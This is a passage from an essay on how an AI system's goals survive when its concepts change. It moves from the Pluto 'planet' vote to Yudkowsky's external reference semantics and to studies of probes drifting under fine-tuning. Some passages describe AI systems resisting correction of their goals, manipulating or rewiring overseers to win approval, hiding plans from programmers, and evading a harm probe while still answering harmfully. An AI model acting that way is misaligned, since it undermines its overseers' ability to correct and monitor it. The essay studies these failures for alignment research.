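where $M$ is the body's mass and $a$ is its average distance from the Sun. At Pluto's distance, 39.5 times the Earth's, a planet needs about 7.5% of the Earth's mass, and Pluto has 0.2%. The Earth would pass at that distance, and would go on passing until it was about ten times further out than Pluto. Stern's example therefore fails on this measure, but his complaint stands, because Pluto would just qualify as a planet if it were in the orbit of Mars.

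The 2006 definition also covers only objects that orbit the Sun, so it leaves out the roughly 6,000 known planets of other stars. The IAU adopted a separate working definition for those in 2018. The 2015 proposal would cover both by replacing "the Sun" with "one or more stars or stellar remnants". It would also drop the roundness test, because anything able to clear its orbit is probably round.

Stern's definition would give the Solar System over 100 planets, including the Moon. Brown (2026), in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet*, thinks this is reason enough to reject it. Most people are sure that the Moon isn't a planet, and the only reason it isn't is that it orbits the Earth, so they already accept that a body's orbit matters. Brown discovered seven of the distant bodies that Stern's definition would make planets, which would make him the most prolific planet discoverer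 in history.

The dispute continues. In April 2026 NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he wanted to "make Pluto a planet again". According to Scientific American's *NASA chief Jared Isaacman hints at campaign to make Pluto a planet again*, he added that NASA was preparing scientific papers to reopen the discussion. Pearson reports that the IAU shows no sign of wanting to reopen it.

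### Goals as guesses about something outside the system

A designer who wants an AI to defer to people has to specify what role human judgements play. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) proposed an answer he called *external reference semantics*. The system treats its goal as something outside itself that it does not fully know. Its current description of the goal is a hypothesis, and what people say about the goal is evidence for or against it.

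Yudkowsky contrasts three ways for a system to hold a goal. Applied to planets, they are:

1. "I am trying to visit whatever my entry for 'planet' contains." The system can succeed by editing the entry.
2. "I am trying to visit round bodies that orbit the Sun." Editing the entry no longer helps, but the system will resist anyone who tries to correct the description.
3. "I am trying to visit the planets, and round bodies that orbit the Sun are my best guess at what those are." The system has a reason to accept corrections and no reason to make up its own.

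The resistance in the second case follows from ordinary planning. Suppose a system has three goals and its programmers want to delete one. Its future self will pursue all three if it stops them, but only two if it lets them. The first future is better by its present goals, so it stops them. Under the third arrangement, the system may be wrong about its goals, and a future self that has heard from the programmers is more likely to be right.

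His worked example concerns "Friendliness", his word for benefiting people and not harming them. The system is considering an action and thinks there is a 90% chance that it is Friendly. It expects its programmer to notice most mistakes and to approve of most good actions, but sometimes to say nothing. Out of 100,000 possible cases, it expects the following:

| What the programmer does | Action is Friendly | Action is not Friendly | Chance that it is Friendly |
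|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| Says nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |
| Objects | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |

The last column is the first number in each row divided by the sum of the first two. Approval or objection leaves little doubt about whether the action is good. Silence slightly raises the probability that it is, because this programmer is more likely to speak up about a bad action than a good one. Yudkowsky calls this increase an unintended consequence. It occurs only if the programmer saw what the system was planning. If the system hid the plan, silence would be equally likely for good and bad actions, and the probability would stay at 90%.

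### Why this differs from wanting approval

A system could instead have the goal of being approved of. The two designs behave alike while the programmer is free to answer honestly, but differently when the system can influence the answer. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that concludes that its real goal is to maximise its programmer's satisfaction, and proposes to rewire the programmer's brain. When the programmer protests, the AI replies that the rewiring will soon make him satisfied with this plan too.

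In the worked example, forcing the programmer to say "Friendly" would fully achieve the goal of a system whose goal is approval. A system that treats approval as evidence would gain nothing, because the programmer would then say "Friendly" in all 90,000 good cases and all 10,000 bad ones, and the probability that a case is good would stay at 90%.

The system does gain from an honest answer. If an action is 90% likely to be Friendly, and a Friendly action earns 1 point while an unFriendly one loses 5, acting without asking earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points on average. Asking first, and holding back only if the programmer objects, raises the average to about 0.85. The system therefore has a reason to keep its programmers able to answer freely, even without a separate goal of listening to them.

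The protection depends on how accurately the system models why people say what they say. A system that had learned the table above but did not account for its own interference would treat a forced "Friendly" as grounds for 99.86% confidence. Yudkowsky gives a related warning about designers who attach numbers to goals, let certain signals raise or lower them, and call the numbers probabilities. Unless the system treats the signals as evidence of something else, its goals will turn out to be stand-ins for the signals.

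### When a vote is a decision

External reference semantics assumes that there was a fact for the programmer to be right about, but sometimes there may not be one. Astronomers in 2006 already knew Pluto's properties and location, and they reported no new observation of it when they voted. If they were choosing a convention, the table does not apply, because no earlier fact would have made a vote one way more likely than the other. Nobody would take the three-vote defeat of "plutonian objects" as evidence that Pluto's class had been called something else. LaPorte and Hendry have the same disagreement about isotopes, where LaPorte sees a decision and Hendry a discovery.

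A designer could avoid the problem by defining planets as whatever the IAU says they are. The vote then settles the matter, but it is no longer evidence of anything, and the system again has an incentive to obtain a particular signal. If its goal is to visit every planet, it has a reason to lobby the IAU to keep the list at eight rather than extend it to a hundred.

The vote was not wholly arbitrary, because some classifications explain more than others. Pearson quotes Brown's view that a poor classification leads scientists to ask the wrong questions. The vote may therefore be evidence of which grouping astronomers find useful, but it is much weaker evidence of what someone wanted when they used the word "planet" in a goal.

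NASA launched the New Horizons probe towards Pluto in January 2006, seven months before the vote, and the probe flew past in July 2015. Suppose an AI had been running the mission with the goal of sending a probe to every planet, and had deferred to the IAU about which bodies were planets. In August 2006 it would have crossed Pluto off its list and had no further reason to look after the probe, even though the scientists wanted to see Pluto as much as before.

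The designer would have done better to make the outside referent "the bodies that the people who set this goal want a probe to visit". The mission's scientists could have said before the vote whether Pluto was one of those. This works because the scientists knew what they wanted, which people don't always know when their picture of the world has just changed.

### Whether later usage can settle earlier reference

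*Temporal externalism*, the view that later events help to settle what earlier words referred to, is another reply to the worry about votes. If it is right, a later decision can complete the meaning of an old goal without replacing the goal. Iikawa and Sasaki require the later theory to explain something that earlier speakers also believed, as with Lavoisier's oxygen.

The Copernican change to "planet" meets that condition much better than the 2006 change does. Ancient astronomers and Copernicus agreed that Mars wanders among the stars and at times appears to go backwards. The Copernican description explains this, because Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun and Earth regularly overtakes Mars. So there is a good case that "planet" already referred to bodies that orbit the Sun, and that the ancients were mistaken about the Sun, the Moon and the Earth. An AI that deferred to astronomers about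 this would have learned something about its goal. The 2006 definition requires a planet to have cleared its orbit, which explains nothing about how it wanders, so there is a much weaker case that this is what Tombaugh meant by "planet" in 1930. The account is also meant for natural kinds, and it is doubtful that planets are one.

The philosopher Jaakko Reinikainen objects that later decisions add nothing to an explanation of what people said earlier, since what Tombaugh knew in 1930 is enough to explain why he called Pluto a planet. Iikawa and Sasaki reply that explaining why people used a word is only part of the task, and that judging whether they succeeded in referring to anything takes a later theory. This is a fair answer for historians of science, but it is less reassuring for a designer, because people's reasons for setting a goal also lie in the past, and a later vote can't change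 them.

This view also has a practical difficulty. If the IAU made Pluto a planet again in 2040, the reference of "planet" might change again for everyone who had used the word before. A system that has to act in the meantime can't wait for the final vote. It could also influence later usage to suit itself, as in the case of gold and platinum.

### Finding the right people to ask

A revision can also break the system's description of the people it defers to. If the old model defined programmers as arrangements of indivisible atoms, nothing in the new model counts as a programmer, and the system has nobody to ask. Defining a programmer as whoever types at a certain keyboard would still work after any change in physics, but it would let anyone who reached the keyboard set the system's goal.

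People are easier to specify than most things because the same person can be recognised in many independent ways, such as by face, voice, memories and the trust of colleagues. A system could identify its programmers much as physicists identified electrons, by requiring several tests to agree. The tests would stop agreeing if a person's mind could be copied into a computer. A thousand copies of one programmer would all remember writing the goal, and the designer would need to have specified in advance whether they share one vote or get one each.

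Even after the system has identified its programmers, it has to decide how far to trust them. Yudkowsky points out that a young system believes its programmers are reliable mainly because they told it so. He doesn't think this circularity is fatal, since a claim to be reliable can be true. But it limits what the programmers can achieve by insisting, because unreliable programmers would say the same. In the worked example, if the system thinks there is a 5% chance that its programmer approves of everything, approval raises its confidence to 99.2% instead of 99.86%, so the chance of a mistake after approval is almost six times as high. Asking the same programmer again would not help much, since a programmer who approves of everything would also approve the second time.

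The choice of which experts a system defers to can determine its goal. A system that deferred to the IAU would list eight planets, while one that deferred to the planetary scientists who signed the petition would probably list many more. Stern told Science Friday that scientists make up their minds "one at a time" and have abandoned the IAU's decision. This suggests polling them individually, but someone would then have to decide who counts as a planetary scientist. A system that deferred to NASA would take its definition from an agency whose head is a political appointee.

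If an AI's goal defers to experts' judgement, whoever controls the experts controls the goal. People objected to the Prague vote over who could vote, who knew about the proposal in time, and who wrote the wording, even though little depended on the result. If an AI with real power deferred to such a body, people would have a strong motive to pack its meetings, and the AI might too. External reference semantics helps a little, because a system should give no weight to a vote it has identified as rigged. But it would first have to detect the rigging, and it would need its own standard for a fair vote.

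### Souls and persons

The stakes are higher for terms that people use to say what matters. An altruist in the eighteenth century who is wondering whether to eat meat might ask a visitor from the present whether animals have souls. The visitor, who doesn't believe in souls, could answer literally, "no, and neither do you", but the altruist might take that as permission to eat anything. The visitor could explain modern theories of consciousness and moral status, but the altruist may leave before the end. Or the visitor could work out why the altruist is asking and say "yes".

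The short answer, "yes", probably leads the altruist to the right decision about what to eat. It treats "soul" as a name for whatever makes it wrong to hurt something, which for many people now is the capacity to suffer. Some people at the time already put the question that way, and Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that animals matter because they can suffer. But the altruist may also believe that souls survive death, and could conclude from "yes" that a painlessly slaughtered cow has lost very little. An answer that suits one decision can mislead the same person about the next, so a system that translates a goal this way has to keep checking what people infer from its answers.

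The visitor's own terms may not be final either. A visitor from a later century might find "suffering" as awkward as we find "soul", because most people would define suffering as a kind of conscious experience, and nobody has a settled account of what conscious experience is.

"Person" raises a problem that "soul" does not, because an AI told to defer to what all persons want has to know who is a person before it can find out what they want. It could ask people whether to treat a chimpanzee as a person, but it can't do so neutrally, because the chimpanzee is not among those it asks. Human institutions have the same difficulty. In 2014 a New York appeals court held that a chimpanzee called Tommy was not a legal person, reasoning that chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. A baby would also fail that test alone, so the court had to add that human beings collectively can bear such duties.

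### How people's own values change

People have revised their picture of the world many times, and knowing how their values carried over would help a designer. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), the writer Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around the house. Its model contains coins, furniture, people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with modern particle physics, and the program crashes because its utility function receives a list of particles instead of coins.

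People who learn particle physics don't crash. Dai thinks this is because they never replace their everyday model of the world with a physical one. They still value things in a model made up of themselves, other people and inert matter, and use physics only for particular predictions. A doctor can use a scanner that depends on quantum mechanics without deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai calls this clever but doubts it will last. If people could make many copies of themselves, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries, the everyday model would stop working and they would have to translate their values into a new one. Perhaps no principled translation exists, in which case some despair would be justified.

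One reader suggested that the everyday model already supplies the translation. A person's senses and habits of thought turn the physical world into a picture of people and things, and the person's values then apply to that picture. Chaining the two steps gives a value for any physical state, which is de Blanc's $U \circ \phi$ with a human mind as the map. However, this map includes the mind's mistakes, so a convincing enough puppet would count as a person.

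Loss of religious faith is a popular example of an ontological crisis, but Dai doesn't think it is a severe one, because a world of gods, people and matter is not very different from a world of people and matter in which the number of gods is zero. Another reader replied that this depends on how the believer ranked different considerations. Someone who put avoiding God's displeasure above everything else may never have had to weigh the other considerations against one another, and after losing faith would have only those to decide by.

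In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Richard Ngo asks whether people's values grow closer together or further apart as their ontologies improve. In his example of values growing closer, an egoist cares only about their own pleasure and a utilitarian cares about everyone's. The philosopher Derek Parfit convinces both that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. The utilitarian has little to change, but a reasonable egoist will start to care somewhat about people who are partly them, so their values move closer.

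In the other example, two people share a strong objection to coercion. Both come to see themselves as made up of parts that want different things, such as a career, friends and a clear conscience, but they disagree about whether their objection applies within a mind. One decides that forcing yourself to do your duty is fine, because only coercing others was ever wrong. The other decides that coercion inside a mind is wrong too, and stops using guilt to overrule the other parts.

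Ngo compares only "reasonable" translations, since an unreasonable one can produce any values. For example, somebody could say that they no longer believe in souls but still value people's souls. Most people would call that irrational, but their standards of rationality also depend on their ontology and may change as it improves. Ngo suspects that these standards will converge more than moral values will, because mathematics constrains them more tightly.

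This matters for any goal that defers to what people would want if they knew more. In 2001, Yudkowsky hoped that a well-built system would correct its programmers' errors so thoroughly that the result would be the same whichever team had built it. If values diverge as Ngo's second example suggests, different teams would get different results, and so might one team that learned the same facts in a different order. A system that predicts two reasonable outcomes could limit itself to actions that both support, as it could with two meanings of "mass". It could also ask people what they want now. The opponents of coercion would have given it the same answers, because neither had yet considered the question that would divide them.

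## Concepts in neural networks after further training

Astronomers know when they changed the definition of "planet" and can debate the change, but most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which aren't given a list of definitions that someone could revise. A network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, that turns an input into an output. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs score well. Developers often train a finished network further, a process called *fine-tuning*, to add a skill or change its manner. Fine-tuning can also change what the network's internal states represent, which may change a goal that depends on those states.

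### Whether a retrained network means the same thing

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank that uses a network called SmartCredit to decide which loan applicants are "high risk". The causal theory of reference doesn't obviously apply to SmartCredit, which has never pointed at a risky borrower and doesn't intend to use words as other speakers do. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the network's outputs get their meaning from training instead, in which programmers label past cases "high risk" or "low risk" and adjust the network until its outputs match. On this *externalist* view, what an output refers to depends on facts outside the network, so nobody could work it out from the weights alone.

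The history may fit more than one meaning. If a programmer mislabels three reliable borrowers as high risk, the labels fit "high risk or one of these three people" better than "high risk". Cappelen and Dever would choose the reading that gives the network's users the most knowledge. The meaning then depends partly on what the users plan to do, so two banks with different lending policies might rightly read the same output differently.

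In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, a programmer trains a network to predict which borrowers will default, then retrains it using how much each mistake costs the bank. Suppose one applicant wants $1,000 and has a 60% chance of defaulting, while another wants $500,000 and has a 5% chance. If a default loses the whole loan, the expected losses are $600 and $25,000. The original network flags the small loan, and the retrained one flags the large loan. The retrained network makes more mistakes about default, but Cappelen and Dever suggest that it has become a detector of *costly* default, and by that standard it hasn't got worse. A second system whose goal is to refuse every flagged loan would now refuse different people, although nobody had edited its goal.

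Cappelen and Dever also describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training. It might correct mistakes in the original labels, settle on a medically better category that only partly overlaps with cancer, or drift to a meaningless pattern in blood chemistry. They find it quite plausible that many questions about what such a system refers to have no answer until people decide how to use it. LaPorte said much the same about heavy water. The externalist answer is still useful to a designer because it bases meaning on the labelled cases, which the designer can keep when the weights change.

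### Attaching a goal to a learned concept

SmartCredit's output is labeled, but researchers have to search inside a network for most of its concepts. A language model, a network trained to predict text, computes several thousand numbers at each layer for each piece of a text. Researchers treat these numbers, called *activations*, as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. The points for harmful requests tend to lie on one side of the points for harmless ones. The direction from the average point for harmless requests to the average point for harmful ones is a simple way to represent the concept of harm.

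A *probe* detects a concept in the activations $h$ by computing a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$. Researchers use labelled examples to choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the result is positive when the concept is present. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to push the network's behaviour towards the concept.

A designer can therefore attach a goal to a probe, for example by having a system stop whenever the probe detects harm. The designer can also use probes to predict rewards during training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained the language model Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false statements by rewarding it when probes predicted that a correction had succeeded. Combined with a monitor that picked out doubtful claims and a step that chose the best of 32 attempted corrections, the trained model made 58% fewer false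 claims. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer errors before correction.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. This kept the meaning of the reward fixed while the trained model changed. But a frozen copy can't recognise anything that only the later model can represent.

When a probe reads the model being trained, training can change the activations it reads without changing the model's behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a 2026 study of harmfulness and honesty, rewarded models for activations that a probe classed as harmless. When the researchers kept the probe fixed, training moved the model's activations to the harmless side, but the model still gave harmful answers. When they refitted the probe after each update, using the same 1,500 labelled answers,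 harmful behaviour fell substantially. Refitting in effect specifies the goal by a sample of labelled answers, which stays fixed while the probe's direction changes.

### Old probes on updated models

Probes can also fail when nobody is training against them. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to two language models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then changed the models in twelve ways and retested the old probes, running 2,520 tests in all. Duan measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

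When the weights were stored less precisely to save memory, the probes' AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and ended below 0.7 in about one test in seven. Probes for personal information were the most fragile.

Most of the information was still in the changed models, since new probes fitted to them recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan could also repair the old probes without labels, by giving both models the same prompts and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. For personal information, AUC returned to about 0.86, almost exactly its original value. The map serves the same purpose as de Blanc's $\phi$, but it is much easier to find because researchers can run both models on the same inputs.

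Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found faster drift in small networks, where the accuracy of probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases. Dingeto also found that one kind of training erased the content, so newly fitted probes failed too, and no map can repair a goal that depends on content the network no longer represents.

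Heavier training doesn't always damage probes more. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests to four models and reused them on two successors of each. One successor was trained on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger reasoning model, and the other was a chat model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

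A rotation by an angle $\theta$ should leave a probe with $\cos\theta$ of its power to separate two round clouds of points. For the reasoning models this predicts 82% to 86%, but the old probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions the probes do not measure, so the distance a concept has moved inside a network is a poor guide to whether a goal attached to it still works. Duan found much more damage, for reasons that are unclear. Duan read a single token (a word or part of one) at six fixed layers, whereas Tsatsos averaged eight tokens at layers chosen because they worked well.

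Tsatsos's probes also had a fault that predates the successors. To keep the probes from relying on vocabulary, the training set included harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). But the original probes still wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of a different set of requests that only sound dangerous. They had partly learned to detect the appearance of harm, which is another case of the qua problem. Even a probe that works just as well after further training will carry this mistake into the new model.

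Repairing a probe by mapping new activations to old ones has a similar limit. The map estimates what the old model would have computed, including its errors. If the old model couldn't distinguish carbon-14 from other carbon, the repaired probe would classify a radioactive diamond as ordinary, even though the new model could distinguish the two.

Steering is less dependable than detection. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models with a steering direction built into their weights. Fine-tuning often brought back the old behaviour but barely reversed the edit, so the behaviour must have returned through other changes to the weights. A designer who checked only that the direction was still in the weights would wrongly conclude that the model still behaved as intended.

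### Comparing whole sets of concepts

A probe tests for one concept that somebody has thought of. To compare many at once, researchers use a *crosscoder*, which learns a shared dictionary of features from two networks' activations on the same text. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains, each feature has one strength for a given input but a separate vector in each network. If the vector has length $d_0$ in the old network and $d_1$ in the new one, the ratio

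$$\frac{d_1}{d_0 + d_1}$$

is near 0 for a feature found only in the old network, near 1 for one found only in the new network, and near 0.5 for a shared one.

The ratio can be wrong in either direction. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base model with its chat version and finds that most of the features a standard crosscoder classes as new are suspect. In some cases the base model already has the feature, but the crosscoder represents it there with other dictionary entries, so a concept that appears new may be an old one. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports the opposite error: the standard method overstates what two networks share when their activations differ substantially. The method is therefore least reliable after a large change, when a designer would need it most.

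*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that changes in the role of existing features may explain fine-tuning better than new features do. Tsatsos reports that a dictionary made for the base model described the chat model's activations only 7% to 8% less well, and that the old features remained relevant but became active in different patterns. A goal attached to such a feature could become misdirected, like the hospital system's goal about stopped hearts.

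### Translating between separately trained networks

A developer may replace a network with one trained from scratch, whose activations can have a different number of dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used neutral sentences to fit linear maps between the activations of three language models from different companies. They then used the maps to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment between the models. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their advantage over chance. If a model's own probe had an AUC of 0.90, a transferred probe that kept 85% of that advantage would have an AUC of 0.84.

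To transfer a probe, Sadeghi and Becker use a matrix $M$ to convert the new network's activations into the old network's, then apply the old weights $w$. The new weights are therefore $M^{\top}w$, the same formula that Lang and Forré derived for moving a goal between ontologies. Steering directions transferred less well than probes in 11 of 12 pairs of models, although only three pairs met the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set for a clear result. Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best direction for steering towards it in 59 of 60 comparisons. In a successor, the old probe might therefore detect what a goal is about more reliably than the old steering direction could make the successor act on the goal.

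These maps need both networks' activations for the same sentences. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a method that translates one network's *embeddings* (lists of numbers that each represent a whole text) into another's without any matched examples. It trains the translation so that an embedding translated there and back should return to where it started, and translated embeddings should be indistinguishable from the second network's own. Unlike de Blanc's method, it has no shared actions or sensor readings, so Newman's objection applies: nothing rules out a wrong translation that preserves the shape of the data.

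### Why separate networks resemble one another

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. If so, when a goal is attached to a concept in one network, that concept should have a counterpart in the next.

Researchers can measure resemblance between networks by comparing nearest neighbours. For each of 1,000 captioned pictures, they find the ten closest pictures in an image network and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model. Unrelated networks would agree on about 1% of these neighbours by chance.

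Gröger and colleagues retested the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they showed that using larger networks, or searching over many pairs of layers, can raise similarity scores without any real convergence. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for shuffled data. With this correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. Larger networks still agreed more about which items are close neighbours, but not about the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction can remove a global trend because of how it treats the best score over many layers, so the question remains open.

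*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the resemblance between language models to their similar designs and the statistics of human language, rather than to a common model of reality. Part of its evidence is that untrained networks with random weights resembled one another more than trained ones did. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity doesn't settle what a representation is about. Two networks that both recognised wolves by the snow around them could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

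The objection is less damaging for goals than for claims about reality. A designer mainly needs the next network to share the concept people had in mind, and training on human text helps with that whether or not the concept matches a deep division in nature. This training may stop helping if a system starts to learn mostly from its own instruments and experiments, and such a system is also more likely to develop an ontology people have never used. The theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which an old concept must survive even then, but none of these similarity scores shows whether those conditions hold.

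### Concept extrapolation

The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes that a system should expect its concepts to break down. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls it *model splintering* when the features a goal relies on stop occurring together, and he calls extending the goal to the new situation *concept extrapolation*.

In Armstrong's main example, a network learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. The face and the word always agree, so a reward for happy pictures could be for either one. The system then gains the ability to change the writing, and can produce an unsmiling face labelled "happy". Armstrong wants it to detect that the face and the word no longer always agree, work out both possible rewards, and avoid settling on one by default. A person could then choose between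 the rewards by labelling a single picture in which the face and the word disagree. His group published a benchmark that tests whether a system can produce the possible rewards.

Armstrong concludes from this work that new evidence about the world can reveal which candidate readings of a goal a system needs to distinguish, before anyone says which reading is right. In a simpler task, each labelled picture shows two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could use hundreds of others, such as the upper left curve of a zero. The labelled pictures don't show which features matter, but unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one do, because the digits vary separately while the parts of each digit stay together.

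This account explains ambiguity well and would have suited "fish oil" in 1818, but it less clearly covers a change of ontology. Armstrong places a repainted car and the loss of the ether on one continuum. In the picture tests, however, the separated features are all visible in the original pictures, whereas anyone who wrote "carbon" into a goal before 1913 would have had no feature in their data for the number of neutrons. Armstrong also says that his mathematical framework can describe toy cases where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails, so he regards the question as mainly experimental.

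### Goals written in language

Turner hoped to use rewards to attach a goal to a network's own concept of diamond, but developers can also write the goal down. A written instruction depends on how the network interprets the words each time it reads them, so it has no stored direction that can go out of date. If further training improves the network's understanding of "harm", its interpretation of an instruction containing that word improves too, but the interpretation can also get worse without any change to the text.

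In the experiments on training against probes, researchers had removed one model's refusals, so it would explain how to make a bomb. After training with an updated probe, it answered the same request with a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that "bomb" can describe a delicious dish. The answer was harmless, but the training had changed how the model interpreted the request rather than teaching it to refuse.

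In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives an example of people extending a written principle without changing its words. The US Declaration of Independence states that "all men are created equal", and Armstrong sees votes for women as a fairly direct extension of that principle. He counts this as a successful extrapolation, though he admits that it seems to contradict what its writers intended. Many of the signers would probably have objected, so it is a doubtful success if the test is whether the people who set a goal would accept the result. A network that extended its instructions as freely might be improving on them or departing from them, and a reader could not tell which from the text alone.

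One way to check what a word means in a network after further training is to translate the network's activations into text. Dingeto tested a published tool that does this for the model Qwen-2.5-7B. A second network could reconstruct the activations well from the tool's explanations, but changing a specific claim in an explanation noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses some cases. Still, the explanations seem to convey the gist better than the details, which matters because two candidate meanings of a goal often differ only in a detail.

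### An experiment that would test a change of ontology

None of these studies tests an ontological crisis. They change a network's skills or manner, replace it with another network trained on similar text, or give it an unfamiliar situation. Duan's models, for example, represented personal information both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved the concept but did not replace it with a new theory.

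Asking a language model about phlogiston would not test this either, because its training data includes what chemists concluded. Researchers would need a network that has to revise its ontology without training on anyone's account of how to do it. They could simulate a chemistry with invented substances and train a network on experimental results and textbooks based on a mistaken theory. The theory would predict everything the simulated instruments could measure at that stage.

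The researchers would then attach the same goals in three ways: through a probe, a reward predictor that reads a frozen copy of the network, and a written instruction. Next they would add instruments whose readings contradict the old theory, and train the network until it predicted those readings, without giving it any textbook on the new theory. Because they had designed the simulated world, they could decide before the second stage what the people setting each goal would accept.

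| What the new instruments reveal about the goal's term | Acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|
| It refers to one real substance, which the theory partly misdescribed | Continue to pursue the same substance |
| It covers two substances that the old instruments couldn't distinguish | Act where both readings agree, and ask where they don't |
| It refers to nothing | Report that the goal is empty |

A second network would receive the same amount of further training on unfamiliar mixtures that the old theory still predicts correctly. If goals failed equally often in both networks, ordinary drift would be enough to explain the failures. If they failed more often in the network that had to revise its theory, the revision would be the more likely cause.

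The hardest part would be showing that the first network had changed its ontology rather than just memorised exceptions to the old theory. Probes could show whether it now represented the two substances separately. The researchers could also test its predictions for combinations of substances that were not in its training data, since a network that had only memorised exceptions would get these wrong.
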